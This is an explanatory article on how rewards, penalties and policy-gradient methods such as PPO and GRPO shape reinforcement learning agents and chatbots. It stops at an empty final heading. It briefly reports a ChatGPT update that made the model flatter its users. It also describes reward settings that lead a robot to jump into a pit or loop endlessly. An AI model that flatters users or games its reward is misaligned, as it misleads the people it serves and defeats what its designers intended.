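# How rewards and penalties shape what reinforcement learning agents do, compared with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in chatbots

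## Agents, policies, rewards and ratings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns what to do from scores. The program acts and receives a score, and a training algorithm then changes the program to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built an early learner of this kind out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. He gave each position its own box, filled the boxes with beads whose colours stood for moves, and picked each move by drawing a bead at random. After a game he added beads to the boxes he had used or removed some, depending on the result. Modern systems use neural networks instead of beads, and have learned by the same basic method to play video games, steer robots and solve mathematics problems.

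Companies also tune chatbots such as ChatGPT partly in this way. Some of the scores come from people, who compare two replies or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under one. How closely a thumbs-down resembles a lost game depends on how the chatbot is trained, and explaining that requires a few precisely defined terms.

### A robot in a corridor

In this example, a small robot starts on square 3 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Square 5 holds a charging dock, and square 1 opens onto a stairwell. At each tick of a clock, the robot rolls one square left or right.

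The *agent* is whatever chooses the moves, here the robot's control program. Everything else is the *environment*. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook that defines most of these terms, treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes the robot's motors and sensors. It also includes the calculation of the score, even if that runs on a chip inside the robot, because the score defines the task and the agent must not be able to set it freely.

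A *state* is the information the agent acts on, in this case the number of the square. It has to include everything about the past that matters for the future. If the dock worked only on even ticks, the state would have to include the tick as well as the square. The *actions* are left and right. An *episode* is one run, which starts on square 3 and ends when the robot reaches the dock or the stairwell.

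The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, one policy is to move left or right with equal probability on every square, and another is to always move right. This robot's whole policy would fit in a table with three rows, one for each square where it still has a move to make. In larger tasks, a neural network computes the probabilities. An agent "chooses" an action only in the sense that the software draws one according to those probabilities.

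The agent receives a *reward* after each action, a single number that may be positive, zero or negative. Suppose the designer sets the reward at +10 for reaching the dock, −10 for reaching the stairwell and −1 for any other move. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. A robot that goes straight to the dock receives −1 and then +10, for a return of 9. A robot that first goes left to square 2 before turning round receives −1 three times and then +10, for a return of 7.

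Often the sum gives later rewards less weight. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once more for every step it lies further ahead:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

At γ = 0.9 the direct route is worth 8 and the detour about 4.6. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The main reason for discounting is to keep returns finite in tasks that never end. Without it, a reward of +1 at every tick adds up to infinity, whereas with γ = 0.9 it adds up to 10. Discounting can also change which behaviour earns the highest return. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot in a maze gets +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. It therefore has no incentive to escape quickly, because it earns the same return whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand.

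The *value function* gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows a particular policy from then on. Without discounting, squares 2, 3 and 4 are worth 8, 9 and 10 to a robot that always goes right, but −7, −3 and 3 to a robot that moves at random. (From square 4, the random robot has an even chance of gaining 10 or of losing 1 and returning to square 3, which is worth −3. The average of 10 and −4 is 3.) The corridor and rewards are the same for both robots, so the values differ only because the policies do. A state's value can also differ sharply from the immediate reward for reaching it. Moving from square 3 to square 4 gives a reward of −1, but square 4 has a positive value for both robots.

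Sutton and Barto base their field on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one such number. States and actions can be long lists of readings and settings, but the reward is always a single number. This hardly matters in the corridor, but for a chatbot that number has to represent everything that makes a reply good.

### A chatbot as a policy

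Language models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which commonly has 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such a model is already a policy. The state is the conversation so far, including the part of the reply the model has already produced, and the action is the next token. Training only has to adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers inside its network, so that sequences with higher rewards become more probable.

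Transitions are simpler for a language model than for the robot, whose wheels can slip. Adding a given token to a text always has the same result, so *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating the value of half-written replies, treats every transition as certain. The episode ends when the model produces a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

The reward is much sparser. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which every token receives a reward of zero except the last, which receives the score for the whole reply. Developers usually set the discount factor, γ, to 1, since replies are finite and the total reward can't grow without limit. A lower value would also shrink the return for early tokens. With γ at 0.99, the return at the first token of a 400-token reply would be less than 2% of the final score,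 even though the opening sentence can determine whether the rest is useful.

Without discounting, the return at every token equals the final score. Some papers therefore describe the same arrangement as scoring every token. For example, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) give every token of a correct answer +1 and every token of a wrong one −1.

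Researchers can also treat the entire reply, rather than each token, as one action with one reward. They call this a *contextual bandit*, after the slot machine, where one pull brings one payout. Both descriptions fit the same training run, but treating a reply as 400 actions instead of one raises the problem of *credit assignment*, or working out which actions deserve credit for the reward. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) objects to the single-action view because a model has to produce its replies from left to right, and a preference between two finished replies doesn't establish which half-finished one was better.

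Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes the single-action view when he compares chatbots with classical agents, and he adds two practical differences. A robot typically starts from a random policy and has to learn everything by trial and error, whereas a chatbot starts from a model that already produces fluent text. The next prompt in a chatbot's training also usually comes from a fixed dataset, regardless of the model's last reply. Whether a user followed bad advice or came back annoyed an hour later is not part of the episode, unless developers treat the whole conversation as one longer episode.

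### From raw text to a tuned chatbot

A chatbot's fluency comes from *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text. The resulting *base model* continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, executive orders and a note about the 2009 calendar. The Allen Institute for AI trained the same Llama model further to make Tülu 3 405B, which gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

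OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, describes the later stages of ChatGPT's training. The model first goes through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns to imitate good replies by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it generates replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes higher-rated replies more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

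The stages differ greatly in size. For Tülu 3, whose developers published the full training recipe, Lambert gives about a million examples for fine-tuning, about a million pairs of replies with a preference for one of the two, and about 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 processor-hours on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, compared with 2.8 million on pretraining its base model. Reinforcement learning's share of computing has grown quickly since, and the order of the stages is no longer fixed. In 2026, several developers train a group of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match them all. Kimi K3's developers used nine specialists.

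### Where the number comes from

In the corridor, the reward comes from a *programmed environment*, which calculates it using a rule the designer wrote. Games work the same way. In chess, for example, the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Lambert's teaching example is a thermostat that receives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target.

Chatbots and reasoning models also learn from *verifiable rewards*, which are given by a program that checks the outcome, for instance by comparing a final answer with an answer key or running a test suite on code. Zhu and colleagues trained their models this way on 7,500 mathematics problems, without human raters. The method works only for tasks that a program can check, so it does not suit tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, which has no answer key.

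For such tasks, developers use human judgement. Paid raters compare replies, and users can choose to leave a *thumbs rating*. Such judgements are called *preference feedback*. A model produces too many replies in training for people to read, so developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what people would prefer. Its output serves as the reward.

When a reward combines several signals, their weights matter as much as their content, as OpenAI says of its own training. Suppose a correct but curt reply scores 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for being liked, while a wrong but charming one scores 0 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 70% of the weight and being liked carries 30%, the curt reply earns the higher reward, 0.76 to 0.27. If the weights are swapped, the charming reply earns more, 0.63 to 0.44, so training pushes the model the other way even though the replies and their individual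 scores are the same.

### Reinforcement and punishment

The word "reinforcement" comes from the psychology of *operant conditioning*, which is how consequences change the voluntary behaviour of animals and people. Psychologists distinguish four cases. In their names, "positive" means that something is added and "negative" means that something is taken away, regardless of whether it is good or bad.

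| Term | What follows the behaviour | Effect on the behaviour | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reinforcement | Something pleasant arrives | More likely | Reaching the dock brings +10 |
| Negative reinforcement | Something unpleasant stops | More likely | Reaching the dock ends the charge of −1 per move |
| Positive punishment | Something unpleasant arrives | Less likely | Rolling into the stairwell brings −10 |
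| Negative punishment | Something pleasant goes away | Less likely | Bumping into a passer-by cancels the +10 at the dock |

Negative reinforcement is the term people most often get wrong. *Operant Conditioning*, a chapter of an open psychology textbook, illustrates it with a seatbelt alarm that beeps until the driver buckles up. Ending the beeping makes the driver more likely to buckle up in future, whereas punishment makes a behaviour less likely.

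Machine learning papers often use these words differently from psychologists. In the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper, "negative reinforcement" means giving wrong answers a reward of −1 so that they become less likely, which a psychologist would call punishment. Other papers keep to the older usage. *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* (Bonyadi, Wang and Ziaei, 2020) lists the four cases correctly and uses "self-punishment" for a rule that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever an action ends a video game.

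Part of the confusion is that psychologists distinguish between adding and removing a stimulus, while a training algorithm works with sums of rewards. Removing a −1 reward and adding a +1 reward both raise the sum by one point. The definition of reward also doesn't require the program to find a number pleasant or unpleasant. "Penalty" is the less ambiguous word for a reward that makes an action less likely compared with the alternatives.

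## How a reward changes what an agent does

A reward changes an agent's behaviour only when a training algorithm uses it to adjust the numbers that determine that behaviour. There are two main families of these algorithms. *Value-learning* algorithms estimate the return each action leads to, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. *Policy-gradient* algorithms adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. Chatbot developers mostly use policy gradients, but value learning makes it easier to see how a reward at the end of a task can change a decision near its beginning.

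### Learning what each move is worth

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The number estimates the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the algorithm updates the entry for that move:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b)]

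The square brackets contain a new estimate of what the move is worth, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the next state. The *step size* α (alpha) sets how far the stored number shifts towards that estimate, so an α of 0.5 shifts it halfway.

Suppose the robot starts on square 3, two moves from the dock, and the rewards are simplified to 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else. γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, every entry starts at 0, and the robot happens to roll right twice in each episode. In the first episode, the move to square 4 brings no reward, and every entry for square 4 is still 0, so the value of that move stays at 0. The move from square 4 to the dock brings a reward of 1, so its value rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the move to square 4 again brings no reward, but the best move from square 4 is now worth 0.5, so the value of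 moving to square 4 rises to α × γ × 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225.

| Episode | Value of moving right from square 3 | Value of moving right from square 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 1 |

The effect of the reward spreads backwards by one square per episode. If the dock were ten moves away, the value of the first move would not rise above 0 until the tenth episode.

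The robot usually takes the action with the highest value. Rolling left from square 3 also gains a positive value if the robot tries it often enough, because the robot can turn round and still reach the dock. That value approaches 0.729, and the robot comes to prefer rolling right only because the value of rolling right, 0.9, is higher.

Estimates built from other estimates can become accurate even if they all start out wrong. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof for a fixed policy in a fully known environment. Each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so when γ is 0.9, less than a tenth of the error remains after 22 rounds. Q-learning doesn't require a known environment, and Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that its values still converge to the correct ones if the step sizes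 shrink at a suitable rate and the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. They add that no method could guarantee finding the best policy under weaker conditions.

The proof also assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Such a table is easy to make for a corridor but impossible for a chatbot, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion different replies of just two tokens. A neural network can estimate the values instead, but then the guarantee no longer holds.

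### Changing the probabilities directly

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) describe another weakness of value learning in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, a tiny change in one estimate can make it choose a different action. A policy with its own adjustable weights changes more smoothly, because a small change in the weights only slightly changes the probability of each action.

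The basic algorithm for adjusting those weights is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined by this rule:

change in θ = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ (theta) stands for the policy's weights and π(a | s) for the probability it gives to action a in state s. The last factor is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, and it gives the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. The reward r minus a reference level b, called the *baseline*, sets how far to move the weights and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for the parts of the formula, from "reward increment" to "characteristic eligibility", Williams's term for the gradient.

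Suppose the robot's policy on square 4 has a single weight w, and the probability of rolling right is 1/(1 + e^−w), which is 50% at w = 0. The gradient is 1 minus the probability of rolling right if the robot rolled right, and the negative of that probability if it rolled left. Let the baseline be 0 and the step size 1. If the robot rolls right and receives a reward of 1, the weight rises by 0.5 and the probability of rolling right rises to 62%. If it rolls left and receives 0, the weight stays the same. Once the probability of rolling right is 90%, another reward of 1 raises the weight by only 0.1 and the probability to about 91%, so rewarding an action changes the policy less when the action was already likely.

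The justification for the rule is the *policy gradient theorem*. Sutton and colleagues state it as

∂ρ/∂θ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ [∂π(s, a)/∂θ] × Q(s, a)

where ρ (rho) is the expected return, d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there and then following the current policy. In words, the way to raise the expected return is to shift probability towards actions with higher returns, with most weight on the states the agent visits most.

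A change in the policy also changes which states the agent visits, but the gradient formula needs no term for this. An algorithm can therefore estimate the gradient from ordinary experience, without a model of the environment. Running the policy produces states in the right proportions, and the algorithm can use the return that follows an action as an estimate of its Q-value, as REINFORCE does.

### Why algorithms subtract a baseline

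Suppose rolling right now brings a reward of 10 and rolling left brings 9, and the robot is still equally likely to roll either way at the start. Without a baseline, rolling right raises the weight by 5, which takes the probability of rolling right to 99%. Rolling left lowers the weight by 4.5, which takes that probability to 1%. The average change is +0.25, so the rule favours the better action on average, but a single episode can leave the robot almost always choosing the worse one.

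Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 from the reward removes the random swings and leaves the average change the same. If the robot rolls right, the rule multiplies +0.5 by a gradient of 0.5 and raises the weight by 0.25. If it rolls left, the rule multiplies −0.5 by a gradient of −0.5, which also raises the weight by 0.25.

Subtracting a baseline from the returns leaves the average policy update unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action the agent took. The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so raising some must lower others by the same total. Shifting every action's return by the same amount therefore has no effect on average, because that amount multiplies changes that sum to zero. Sutton and colleagues show that the baseline can be any function of the state, and that a poor one makes the estimated updates noisier but not wrong on average. They recommend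 using the best available estimate of the state's value.

With that baseline, the *advantage* multiplies the gradient. The advantage is how much better or worse an action did than the policy's average in that situation. A positive advantage makes an action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, whatever the sign of the original reward.

### PPO and GRPO

Two later policy-gradient algorithms account for much of the training of language models. OpenAI researchers developed the older one, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for robots and video games. Generating experience is expensive, so it is tempting to make several updates with the same batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that doing this with the ordinary policy gradient often changed the policy so much that its performance collapsed. PPO instead maximises

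min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and the ratio is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. The clip function holds the ratio between two limits. With ε (epsilon) at 0.2, an action that started at 30% and has a positive advantage adds nothing more to the objective once its probability reaches 36%. If its advantage is negative, there is no further gain from pushing it below 24%. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms, the limit applies only to changes that look like improvements. If a good action has become less likely, the full loss still counts.

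Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result 1. PPO scored 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The second score was negative because training on one task left the robot far worse than a random policy.

PPO usually gets its baseline from a second neural network that estimates values. For a language model, that network is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because it has to estimate a value at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. The paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes this network. Instead, the model writes several answers to the same question, and their average reward serves as the baseline.

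Suppose a model writes four answers, and the one correct answer gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below. GRPO then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.433 under the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). The resulting advantages are about +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely, even though the wrong answers' rewards were 0 rather than negative.

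Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. In the groups of 64 answers that DeepSeek used, a single correct answer has an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half are correct. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out both this division and the division by answer length. Without the division by the standard deviation, the single correct answer has an advantage of 0.98, compared with 0.5 for each correct answer when half are correct.

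In the DeepSeek paper, GRPO training on about 144,000 questions raised a model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

If all four answers score the same, whether perfect or useless, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The DAPO algorithm discards such groups before the update (*NGRPO*, 2025). According to *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026), the problem grows as training succeeds, because the model answers more and more questions correctly on every attempt.

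Very hard questions cause the same problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if each answer has a small chance p of being correct, the chance that a group of G answers contains a correct one is about G × p. If the model gets a question right once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and contribute nothing.

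### One score for thousands of tokens

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A correct solution of 10,000 tokens may include a false start of 3,000 tokens, and training makes the false start more likely along with the rest. If a solution is correct until a mistake in the last line, training makes the good reasoning before it less likely.

The method still works because many of these errors cancel out. Suppose the four answers in the example are equally long and begin with the same sentence. That sentence gets one push of +1.73 and three of −0.58, which sum to zero. Only the parts where the answers differ change the policy. Over thousands of groups, a useful step appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so its probability gradually rises. The speed of this rise depends on how many irrelevant choices surround the useful step.

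*From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey by Zhang (2026), compares how much text models produce on different tasks. A school mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, whereas DeepSeek's R1 model used about 23,000 on average for problems from a 2025 competition. An agent that fixes software may call tools dozens of times, and in one set-up agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, with a single score at the end. If such an agent fails because of one bad tool call on its third turn, the dozens of sensible actions that follow get the same negative advantage as the mistake. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. One group of researchers found that agents trained this way fell into repetitive behaviour.

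The survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, most of which propose a way to assign credit more precisely. VinePPO (2025) has the model finish a solution several times from each of several intermediate points, then averages the scores for each point. If eight of ten continuations succeed from just before a step but only three of ten from just after it, the step probably did harm. This method doesn't need a value network, but the model has to generate much more text. Segment policy optimisation (2025) reduces the amount of extra text by estimating values only at the boundaries between longer stretches of reasoning, such as setting up an equation and solving it.

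Other methods estimate how much each part of a finished solution contributed. SPRO (2025) removes one step and measures how much the chance of a correct answer falls. It reports training 3.4 times as efficient as standard GRPO, though Zhang warns against ranking methods by figures from papers with different set-ups. Removing one step at a time can mislead when two steps do the same job, since either looks unnecessary while the other is present. SCAR (2025) addresses this with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a segment's contribution over every possible order of adding the segments. The exact calculation needs 1,024 combinations for ten segments and more than a billion for thirty, so SCAR uses a sample of them.

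Developers can also train a *process reward model* to score each step. DeepSeek's paper included a version of GRPO that used one and set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. Adding up scores lets a model raise the total by padding its answer with safe steps. For example, ten harmless steps at 0.9 and one fatal error at 0.1 add up to 9.1. PURE (2025) uses the lowest score instead of the sum, so the same answer gets 0.1.

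Some tasks make it easier to assign credit. In generative retrieval, a model finds a document by writing the document's identifier token by token, and a program can compare each token with the correct one. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) describes a method that scores each position this way and limits learning from later tokens if earlier ones were wrong, since an identifier with a wrong token can no longer lead to the right document.

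The methods that rerun a solution from the middle are less reliable for agents that act in the world, because feeding the same text back into a model does not restore a web page that has since changed. Logs alone may not even show whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose an agent always retries when a server is up and always waits when it is down, and the task succeeds every time. If the log omits the server's state, it is equally consistent with retrying being the better general policy and with waiting being better. Zhang proves a general version of this result and concludes that researchers must either restore the full state of the environment before comparing two actions or rely on assumptions they cannot confirm from the log.

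### Behaviour that never occurs

All of these algorithms learn from actions the agent has taken, so a solution that a model never produces can't be rewarded. That solution may also become less likely during training. Suppose a model gives the usual approach to a problem a probability of 60%, and an unusual but better one 1%. If rewards raise the usual approach to 80% and the others shrink in proportion, the better approach falls to 0.5% even though the model never tried it.

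*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a simple puzzle world. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games in which, for example, a key opens a locked chest four times out of five. In a few games the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers varied how often the training games showed a player switching to the hammer at that point. They then trained the models further with a version of GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for getting out of the room.

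When the games showed the switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it, but none of 90 runs did when the games showed it in at most 1 of 232. In those 90 runs, training cut the small probability that the models gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The key usually worked, so rewards kept making the models more likely to choose it.

Before training, the researchers could calculate the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch to the hammer and win. This number predicted well whether a run would learn the switch. A run had a 50% chance of learning it with about 35 such groups, a 10% chance with 10, and a 90% chance with 80. The number of groups mattered more than the number of attempts, because a second success within a group adds little to the first. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch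 in groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did in groups of 256.

Whether a model learns the switch therefore depends partly on how many attempts it gets. With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, which none of the earlier runs had done. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine kinds of obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned on the other obstacles to change tools after repeated failures. A skill therefore has to succeed somewhere in training, but not in every situation where the model later uses it. The threshold of 35 groups was found in these tiny models and changed when the researchers changed the training recipe, so it can't be assumed to hold for a commercial chatbot.

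Larger models show a similar pattern in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of one team's reinforcement learning, reports that first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The model became more reliable at solutions it could already find but lost some of the rare ones.

Developers therefore need ways to make a model try new things, which researchers call *exploration*. Language models explore mainly through random sampling of tokens, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Developers can increase exploration by raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable, or by adding a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. Neither helps much with long problems, because the chance of a correct solution falls exponentially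 with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error in 36% of attempts, and 100 steps in 0.6%.

*POPE* (2026) tested methods of this kind on problems that a model with 4 billion weights mostly could not solve. After long training, the model earned some reward on about 6% of them. Encouraging it to produce more varied tokens barely changed the share of problems it failed in all eight attempts.

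A more promising approach is a *curriculum*, which starts with easier problems. The skills a model learns from them can make a first success on harder problems likely enough to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that this can enable a model to solve problems its base model could not. That fits the results with the hammer, where the limit moved once the right action succeeded often enough.

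### Data from the current policy

When a model cannot find a solution, supervised fine-tuning can train it on one from a stronger model or a textbook. Policy gradients handle such examples badly, even with a reward attached, because the policy gradient theorem takes its average over what the current policy does. Researchers call data from the current policy *on-policy* and data from anywhere else *off-policy*. Off-policy data contains states and actions in the wrong proportions for this average.

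When an algorithm learns from actions chosen by an older policy, it can correct for the mismatch by weighting each action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. The correction is exact on average, but it can be extremely noisy. If the older policy took an action 1% of the time and the current one takes it 50% of the time, each old example counts 50 times, and a few lucky or unlucky examples can dominate the update. PPO's clipping limits this noise but makes the correction somewhat less accurate. DeepSeek's researchers avoided the problem in their GRPO experiments by making only one update after each round of answers, so they always updated the same policy that had written the answers.

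The mismatch is far greater when the text comes from another source. *POPE* applied a weighted policy gradient to correct solutions that the model had not written. Training reduced the model's confidence in the tokens it had previously favoured but did not teach it to reproduce the correct solutions, and its choices became close to random.

Q-learning can use old data much more easily. Each update needs only a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and is calculated as if the agent took the best next action, whatever it really did. Watkins and Dayan note that the moves need not be consecutive, and that an agent can learn from the same remembered move more than once. A robot's log from last year can still improve its value estimates, as long as the corridor has not changed.

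Ratings of chatbot replies go out of date faster under a policy gradient. If a user gave a thumbs-down to a reply from last year's model, and the current model would almost never write that reply, making it even less likely hardly changes what the current model does.

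## What makes a reward a penalty

Whether a reward acts as a penalty depends on what the agent could have received by doing something else. A reward of 0 can make an action less likely, as it did for the wrong answers in the GRPO example. The robot's first move towards the dock was the best action available, even though its reward was −1.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose every episode lasts exactly n steps, and a designer adds a constant c to every reward. The return becomes

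(R₁ + c) + (R₂ + c) + … + (Rₙ + c) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) + nc

The extra nc is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies or the differences between their expected returns. If the task never ends and the discount factor γ is below 1, the constant adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every policy's expected return. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the ranking, because it multiplies all those differences by that number.

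*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) uses this fact in a thought experiment about a program that balances a pole on a cart. The program receives a reward of 0 at each step until the pole falls, and then −1. If it runs for a fixed number of steps, adding a large enough constant to every reward makes them all positive without changing the best sequence of actions. Tomasik finds it absurd that this could turn suffering into happiness, since an agent that recoiled from injury would still recoil. He also finds it hard to say whether the program is seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one. He allows for a rare exception when the environment reacts to the reward number itself. For example, if a robot displayed its last reward and its owner smiled only at positive ones, adding the constant would change what the robot sees next.

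### When the agent can end the episode

The proof fails if the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts. Suppose the robot is in a longer corridor, with a goal worth +10 five steps to the right and a pit worth −1 one step to the left. Reaching either ends the episode, every step gives a negative reward, and there is no discounting.

| Cost per step | Return for reaching the goal | Return for jumping into the pit | Better choice |
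|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 5 = 5 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Goal |
| 2 | 10 − 10 = 0 | −1 − 2 = −3 | Goal |
| 3 | 10 − 15 = −5 | −1 − 3 = −4 | Pit |

Raising the penalty per step from 1 to 3 is the same as subtracting 2 from every reward. That takes 10 points off the five-step route but only 2 off the one-step route into the pit. The pit becomes the better choice once the penalty passes 2.75, so a designer who raised it to 3 to make the robot hurry would have trained it to jump into the pit.

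Raising every reward too far causes the opposite problem. If each step gives a reward of −1, adding 2 makes it +1, and the robot can then earn more by rolling back and forth indefinitely than by reaching the goal. Tomasik likewise argues that when an agent's lifetime can vary, negative rewards favour ending it as soon as possible and positive rewards favour prolonging it.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier work on constant shifts had overlooked this effect of endings. The effect also matters when an algorithm learns the reward from people's comparisons of behaviour, because comparisons can leave the constant undetermined. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the choice of constant can then decide whether ending a task is desirable.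 One remedy is to treat a finished episode as continuing forever in a final state with a reward of 0, and another is to make all episodes the same length.

Chatbots mostly avoid the problem because each reply gets a single score, and a constant added to every score cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the baseline. A constant added for every token would not cancel out, because its total depends on the reply's length. For example, a penalty of 0.001 per token would subtract 0.1 from the score of a 100-token reply and 1 from the score of a 1,000-token reply, so it would favour short replies.

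### Shifted rewards in practice

Even when episodes have a fixed length, one set of rewards may be harder to learn from than another with the same best policy. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to protect a simulated computer network from an attacker who spreads from machine to machine. Every episode lasted 100 steps. They compared agents trained on different rewards by counting how many machines the attacker held at each step.

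At first, negative rewards looked harmful. Across networks of 2 to 50 machines, agents that received +1 whenever the whole network was clean lost an average of 2.7 machines to the attacker. Agents that received −1 for each machine lost averaged 6.3, and those that received −1 only when the attacker held the entire network averaged 10.3.

To find out whether the minus sign was responsible, the researchers subtracted 1 from the most successful of these rewards, so that a clean network scored 0 and any other state scored −1. On a network of 10 machines, the shifted reward worked about as well as the original, and sometimes better. Replacing the −1 for each lost machine with +1 for each safe one also made little difference, so the sign was not the main cause. The −1 for losing the entire network failed because it gives the same score for losing nine machines out of ten as for losing none, and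 because the agent receives the penalty less often as the defence improves, so it has less to learn from.

Bates and colleagues then tried a wider range of constants, and this time the shifts badly damaged learning. They traced the damage to their implementation of PPO, which capped the combined size of the updates to the policy and to the network that estimates values. Subtracting 1.5 from every reward lowered the value of the worst state from 0 to about −19, so the value estimates needed large corrections. These corrections took up most of the capped total and left little for the policy.

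After the researchers gave the two networks separate limits and adjusted some other settings, the shifts mattered much less. In the simpler version of the task, where the attacker and defender always moved in the same order, 249 of 250 runs reached the best score. In the hardest version, agents still lost an average of 5.0 machines with the largest shift, compared with 2.7 with no shift.

In Q-learning, a shift also changes how the agent explores. Müller and Kudenko show that if all value estimates start at 0, a positive reward raises an estimate on its first update and a negative reward lowers it. If every reward is negative, each action the agent tries soon looks worse than the untried ones, so it tries them all. If every reward is positive, the first action it tries looks best, and it may repeat that action for a long time before finding a better one.

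### How rewards and penalties set a threshold

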